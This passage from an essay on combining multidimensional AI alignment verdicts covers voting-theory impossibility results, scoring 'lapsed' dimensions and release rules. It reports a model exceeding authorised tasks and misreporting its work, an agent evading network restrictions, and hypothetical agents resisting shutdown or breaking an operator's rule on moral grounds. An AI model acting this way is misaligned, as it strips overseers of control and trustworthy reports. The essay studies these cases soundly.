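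The most cautious rule is Dung's for "more of an agent than", under which one system must dominate the other, doing at least as well on every dimension and better on one. The rule needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked, as it did with half the pairs in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table. More dimensions make this worse. If levels on $n$ dimensions varied independently and there were no ties, the chance that one of two systems dominated the other would be

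$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^n=2^{1-n}.$$

If scores on different dimensions are independent, the chance that one of two systems scores higher on every dimension is a half with two dimensions, an eighth with four and a sixteenth with Dung's five. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and about 42 of those would be unranked with five dimensions. Somewhat more pairs of actual systems can be ranked, because capable systems tend to score well on several dimensions at once.

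Applying Dung's rule to alignment raises another difficulty. A system without a self-model has a level of zero on self-modelling, which can be compared with other systems' levels, but its alignment on self-modelling has no number. The rule can therefore compare two systems' agency in cases where it can't compare their alignment.

Someone who wants to rank every pair of agents could call one better aligned than another if it does better on most dimensions. Suppose three agents rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on goals; B, C, A on autonomy; and C, A, B on planning. A then beats B on goals and planning, B beats C on goals and autonomy, and C beats A on autonomy and planning. None of the three is best by this method, because each loses to another.

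The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that this trouble isn't peculiar to counting. His theorem concerns voting and other collective choices, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), it answers a basic question about which procedures turn people's preferences into a collective ordering. D’Ambrosio and Hedden replace the people with dimensions. Suppose we know only the order in which at least three systems come on each dimension, and can't compare a gain on one dimension with a gain on another. We want a rule that

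- gives a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the orders on the dimensions;
- puts one system above another if it does better on every dimension;
- compares two systems without regard to how any third one does;
- doesn't let a single dimension decide every comparison in which it has a preference.

No rule for combining the separate verdicts meets every condition for "aligned". If we insisted on all the conditions, we could say that one system is better aligned than another in some respect, but never overall.

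D'Ambrosio and Hedden find that conclusion implausible for most adjectives, because people use "healthier than" all the time without apparent confusion. They would rather give up the ban on comparing dimensions, or the demand for a complete and consistent ranking. Without one of these requirements, several aggregation functions may fit an adjective equally well. They think this is usually the case and that it makes comparisons vague. "A is better aligned than B" is determinately true if every function that fits "aligned" ranks A above B, determinately false if none does, and otherwise indeterminate.

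On this view, it could be settled that one of the director's two agents is at least as well aligned as the other, but unsettled which one. The agents would then differ from a pair that Dung's rule leaves unranked. This difference matters little to her while she is choosing, since she lacks an answer either way. But if the trouble is vagueness, she can reasonably remove it by deciding how much each dimension matters to her firm.

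She might also want the weights to vary with the kind of system. D'Ambrosio and Hedden mention that agility could matter less to a horse's athleticism than to a basketball player's. Similarly, staying within its authority could matter more for an agent that moves money than for one that suggests recipes. Two agents with the same score on every dimension could then differ in how well aligned they are overall.

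### Dimensions on different kinds of scale

Weights make sense only if it is meaningful to multiply and add the scores. Hedden and Nebel (2024) point out in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* that the dimensions of one concept may not all have such scores. On an ordinal scale, only the order means anything, as with first, second and third in a race. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences are also meaningful, but zero is arbitrary, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero isn't arbitrary, so one thing can be twice as long as another.

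An overall alignment score could easily mix different kinds of scale. The share of payments that an agent makes within its authority has a meaningful zero, but a reviewer who grades its aims as poor, fair or good has only ranked them. Suppose she writes the grades as 1, 2 and 3 and adds them to a mark out of ten for staying within authority. Agent P has good aims and a mark of 6, while agent Q has fair aims and a mark of 9, so Q scores higher, by 11 to 9. If she had written the grades as 1, 2 and 10, which keeps them in the same order, P would have scored higher, by 16 to 11.

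The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved a general result about such cases, and Hedden and Nebel set out a version of it. Suppose the dimensions fall into two or more groups, each with its own scale, and no one can compare scores across groups. The rule for combining them must produce a full ranking from any scores, use only the scores, rank a system higher if it scores higher on every dimension, and not depend on arbitrarily tiny changes in the scores. It must also give the same ranking when someone replaces the scores with other numbers that carry the same information, as the reviewer did with her grades. Any such rule ranks systems by one group of dimensions alone. The other dimensions can't even break ties, so it is hard to see why anyone would call them dimensions of the concept.

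Hedden and Nebel consider several ways to avoid the theorem, three of which bear on alignment. One is to let tiny changes matter by putting the dimensions in strict order of priority, so that autonomy counts only when two agents tie on goals. But an agent that scores 0.901 on goals and ignores every spending limit would then rank above one that scores 0.900 and respects them all.

Another option is to deny that more is always better on a dimension. For example, a director may want some autonomy but not too much. Hedden and Nebel prefer to keep the principle and redescribe the dimension as closeness to the ideal amount. This redescription works well for verdicts on level, where the score already depends on what the principals want.

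A third option is to pick only a winner, or a set of acceptable options, instead of ranking everything. They think this is sometimes enough, for example when people unsure which moral theory is right only need to know which actions are permissible. It isn't enough for concepts that have a comparative, such as "better aligned than", because a comparative requires ranking the losers too. They also suspect that similar impossibility results apply to rules that only pick winners.

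They answer that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement and of how measurement limits the ways people may combine dimensions. They don't offer a rule for combining dimensions, and they doubt that one rule would suit every concept. So the theorem doesn't prove that overall alignment is impossible. But an evaluator who adds a grade for aims to a percentage for authority still has to explain why she chose those numbers.

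### What should a lapsed verdict contribute?

Both Arrow's theorem and Khmelnitskaya's assume that every system can be ranked on every dimension. Hedden and Nebel's framework, for example, assigns each alternative a number on each dimension. A footnote in D'Ambrosio and Hedden comes closest to addressing lapsed verdicts. There they restrict the demand for a complete ranking to things that are at least as F as themselves, so that nobody has to rank something to which F doesn't apply. When "aligned" applies to a system on some dimensions but not others, an evaluator can't combine the scores until she has a gap rule, which specifies what a lapsed verdict contributes.

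Suppose the director's firm also has a single-session assistant. It drafts letters on request, can open files without asking, and forgets everything when the conversation ends. It makes no plans and has no representation of itself, so it is neither aligned nor misaligned on those two dimensions. The director scores each system from 0 to 1 on how well its conduct suits her, and chooses weights that add up to 1.

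| Dimension | Weight | Invoice agent | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Autonomy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Planning | 0.2 | 0.8 | lapsed |
| Self-modelling | 0.1 | lapsed | lapsed |

The available scores add up to $0.36+0.12+0.16=0.64$ for the invoice agent and $0.30+0.21=0.51$ for the assistant. These are the totals if a gap counts as 0. If a gap counts as 1, the invoice agent gains 0.1 and the assistant gains 0.3. If the director leaves gaps out, she divides each total by the weight of the remaining dimensions, 0.9 for the invoice agent and 0.7 for the assistant.

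| Gap rule | Invoice agent | Assistant | Better aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count gaps as 0 | 0.64 | 0.51 | invoice agent |
| Count gaps as 1 | 0.74 | 0.81 | assistant |
| Leave gaps out and rescale | 0.71 | 0.73 | assistant |

The ranking depends on how a gap is scored, even though neither system's conduct changes. If a gap scores $v$, the invoice agent's total is $0.64+0.1v$ and the assistant's is $0.51+0.3v$. The two are equal at $v=0.65$, and the invoice agent ranks higher below that value and the assistant above it.

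Leaving gaps out gives the same total as filling each gap with the system's own average, so it isn't a neutral choice. The invoice agent has no self-model, but in effect it gets 0.71 for one because it averages 0.71 on the other dimensions. The assistant's lead also depends on the choice of weights. With weights of 0.5 for goals and 0.2 for autonomy, and the other two unchanged, the invoice agent leads instead, with a rescaled score of 0.77 to the assistant's 0.74.

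Counting gaps as either 0 or 1 has strange effects when a developer upgrades a system. Suppose the invoice agent acquires a notion of shutdown and resists it nearly every time, scoring 0.1 on self-modelling. If gaps had counted as 0, its total would rise from 0.64 to 0.65. Suppose instead that it accepts shutdown nearly every time and scores 0.9. If gaps had counted as 1, its total would still fall from 0.74 to 0.73.

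The director could avoid gap rules by comparing the two systems only on the dimensions they share. On goals and autonomy, the invoice agent averages 0.69 and the assistant 0.73. But comparisons of this kind can run in a circle, as counting dimensions can. Imagine three agents with the same score on goals and one lapse each:

| Agent | Autonomy | Planning | Self-modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | lapsed | 0.5 |
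| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | lapsed |
| C | lapsed | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A beats B on autonomy, B beats C on planning, and C beats A on self-modelling.

She could also give each system a range, from its total with gaps scored as 0 to its total with gaps scored as 1. That gives 0.64 to 0.74 for the invoice agent and 0.51 to 0.81 for the assistant. A range is right when nobody has measured the missing score, because the true total lies within it, but it is misleading for a lapse, because there is no true total.

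A better way to choose a gap rule is to ask whether the director wants the missing capacity. If she wants an agent with no idea of shutdown, the gap meets her requirement and can count as 1. If she needs an agent that plans ahead, the assistant's lack of planning is a shortcoming and can count as 0. If she doesn't care, she can leave the gap out. If she wants both systems to plan and neither to have a notion of shutdown, the invoice agent gets 0.74 and the assistant gets $0.51+0.1=0.61$.

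But when she fills in numbers this way, she is judging whether the system has the right level of a capacity, rather than how it uses that capacity. Verdicts on level always apply. Her total therefore mixes verdicts on level with verdicts on use. It could still help her choose a product, but it would be a poor measure of how well the assistant behaves.

### Combining yes-or-no verdicts

The director could drop the numbers and record only whether each system is aligned on each dimension. Suppose a score of at least 0.6 counts as aligned. The invoice agent is then aligned on goals and planning but misaligned on autonomy, while the assistant is aligned on goals and autonomy but neither aligned nor misaligned on planning. If being aligned overall means being aligned on every dimension, she needs a logic for "and" that can handle a part with no value.

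The logician Stephen Kleene described two ways to evaluate an "and" sentence when some of its parts are neither true nor false. In strong Kleene logic, the sentence is false if any part is false, even if another part has no value. It is true if every part is true, and otherwise it has no value. In weak Kleene logic, the whole sentence has no value if any part has none. A third option is to ignore the dimensions that have no verdict, so that a system is aligned overall if at least one verdict applies to it and every verdict that applies is favourable.

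| Rule | Invoice agent | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Kleene | misaligned | no verdict |
| Weak Kleene | no verdict | no verdict |
| Skip the gaps | misaligned | aligned |

Weak Kleene logic gives the wrong result for the invoice agent. Under it, an agent that knowingly paid fraudsters would not count as misaligned overall if it had no notion of shutdown. A developer could protect a bad product from criticism by removing its self-model.

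Strong Kleene logic does better because it treats good and bad verdicts differently, as ordinary speech does with "healthy" and "sick". One fault is enough to make the agent misaligned, whatever is missing elsewhere. But no system with a gap can be aligned overall, which is a serious drawback if nearly every system has one. Kleene had in mind calculations that never deliver an answer, and his strong tables give a result only when the missing answer couldn't have changed it. That caution suits a verdict nobody has tested yet, but not one that has lapsed, because then no answer is missing that could change the result.

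Skipping the gaps therefore seems the best of the three options for lapsed verdicts, and strong Kleene logic the best for unmeasured ones. But skipping gives the assistant the same overall verdict as a system that passes on all four dimensions. The director can list the dimensions that have no verdict beside the overall one, so that her board doesn't take "aligned" as an assurance about planning, which the assistant has never done.

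These rules all miss a fault that comes only from a combination, such as the bakery agent's long horizon and wide permissions, unless the evaluator has already made one verdict conditional on the other.

### Is there an overall "ought"?

So far the separate verdicts have shared a target, which is what the director wants. She can decide how much more she cares about authority than about planning, even if she has never thought about it before. Philosophers disagree about whether an overall verdict can also combine standards that nobody has set, such as morality, law and self-interest. Baum's "all things considered" alignment would have to combine standards like these.

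Suppose the director forbids the invoice agent to email anyone outside the firm. The agent works out from a supplier's invoice that a school kitchen has received flour containing nuts, and it emails the school a warning. It has acted wrongly by her rule but rightly by most moral standards. Is there a further question about what it ought to have done overall?

David Copp argues that there is no overall verdict. To say that morality outranks the director's rule, one needs a standard for ranking them. If that standard is morality itself, morality will come first, but a ranking by the director's rule could equally put that rule first. If it is a third standard, one can ask what makes that one supreme. Derek Baker is also sceptical about an "ought" that doesn't belong to any particular standard. On their view, the agent was right by one standard and wrong by the other, and there is no further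 verdict about what it ought to have done overall.

Ruth Chang thinks separate verdicts can sometimes support an overall one. People confidently compare different values when a great deal of one is at stake and very little of the other. Almost everyone would readily say that preventing a child's allergic reaction is better overall than keeping a rule about email. Chang takes such judgments to show that a more comprehensive value includes both considerations, even if we have no name for it. She doesn't think this value ranks every pair of options, and Hedden and Nebel list her among those who reject completeness.

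A sceptic can reply that people who make this judgment are judging morally and would give the same answer if asked only about morality. The email case doesn't refute that. Stronger evidence against the sceptic would be cases where nearly everyone thinks a large benefit to the person acting outweighs a tiny moral fault, since morality alone couldn't explain those judgments so easily. Telling a small lie to keep a job one loves might be such a case, though some people would say morality permits the lie.

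Whether the director's four verdicts add up to an overall one doesn't depend on this dispute. Copp and Baker object to an "ought" that stands above every standard, not to combining several demands within a single standard. An agent can be aligned overall with what the director wants even if there is no fact about whether it is aligned overall across all standards. The dispute would matter to someone who wanted to combine her verdict with the regulator's and the moral philosopher's in a single score. If Copp is right, the weights in that score would come from whoever compiled it. On Chang's view, the weights could be right or wrong, but the view doesn't specify them.

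### "Very low" alignment risk

Anthropic publishes reports called system cards, which combine the results of many tests into brief conclusions. Its card for Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026) describes evaluations covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, and gives one overall conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from deploying the model remains low given the company's current safeguards.

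System cards from the summer of 2026 also give a single rating for alignment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". So models with the same rating can differ in risk, which the rating alone doesn't show. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic also rates Opus 5's risk as very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

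These ratings measure risk rather than alignment, so a clumsy model with bad aims could get a better rating than a brilliant one with slightly bad aims. A missing capacity always counts in a model's favour, because a model that can't plan, for example, poses no risk through its planning. The director's question about whether a missing capacity is worth 0 or 1 doesn't arise, because a good risk rating doesn't imply that the model has behaved well.

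Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as very low risk. It says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This resembles Dung's rule for comparisons. If one model is no more capable than another in any respect and no worse in its conduct, its risk should be no higher, however the different respects are weighted. But "not more capable *overall*" is a weaker claim than "not more capable in any respect". A model could be worse than Fable 5 at most things but better at the one thing that would make a bad aim dangerous. The card's remaining evidence has to rule that out.

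*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* criticises the earlier card on similar grounds. It praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but objects that some reassuring conclusions rely on comparisons or evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt. It concludes that some verdicts, including "very low", are more confident than the methods warrant, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. This kind of fault is harder to see in a single overall rating. If an evaluation of one capacity turns out to be weak, readers have to work out how much the rating relied on it, whereas with separate verdicts they would know which one to doubt.

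### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports two main faults. The model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation or on how it reported its work. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on both evaluations.

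Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. This persistence belongs to goal-directedness, while exceeding authority is a fault of autonomy. Honest reporting fits the agency profile less neatly because, although it requires some representation of the model's own actions, honesty is a standard rather than a dimension.

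Dung's rule wouldn't rank GPT-6.1 Astra against its predecessor, because each did better on something. OpenAI still had to decide whether to release it, and could do so without settling which model was better aligned overall. A simple decision rule would be to set a minimum score $m_d$ for each kind of conduct that matters and release a model only if it reaches all of them:

$$\text{release} \iff x_d\ge m_d \text{ for every } d \text{ that applies}.$$

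With a rule like this, extra persistence can't make up for exceeding authority. Jain's talk of a "bar" suits this reading.

One decision can't show which rule OpenAI used, though. Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that it is hard to keep an agent within scope while letting it push through obstacles. If OpenAI adds up gains and losses, a large enough penalty for deception would have produced the same decision. A case where a model fell just short on scope but improved enormously elsewhere would distinguish the two rules, because minimum scores would block the model while a weighted total might let it through.

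A release rule need not be an overall verdict on alignment, although "good enough to release" sounds like "aligned enough overall". A firm could reasonably refuse to sell a model to the public and still give it to ten testers who approve every action. The model's conduct would be equally well aligned in both settings, and only the decision would differ. Safeguards can also change a decision. After an agent got round its network restrictions in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Cutting off access limits what a model can reach even if the model is no better at staying within its authority.

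Decision rules do have to avoid some of the traps that overall rankings face. Suppose a developer releases each new version if it beats the last on most of three tests, and the scores on those tests go like this:

| Version | Staying in scope | Honest reporting | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each new version beats the last on two of the three tests, but version 4 scores lower than version 1 on all three. Fixed minimum scores prevent this. With a minimum of 4 on each test, the developer would have stopped at version 1.

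OpenAI seems to have treated the faults as problems to trace and repair. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause, and reward the correct behaviour in further training. The separate findings are more useful for that work than an overall verdict. By November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

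A release rule also needs to cover what happens when a verdict lapses. The condition "for every $d$ that applies" lets a model without tools pass with no score for staying in scope, which is reasonable until a customer connects the model to her bank account. The developer could therefore attach a condition to each missing score. For example, a model with no score for scope could be sold as a chat program but not given access to payments until somebody has tested how it uses them.
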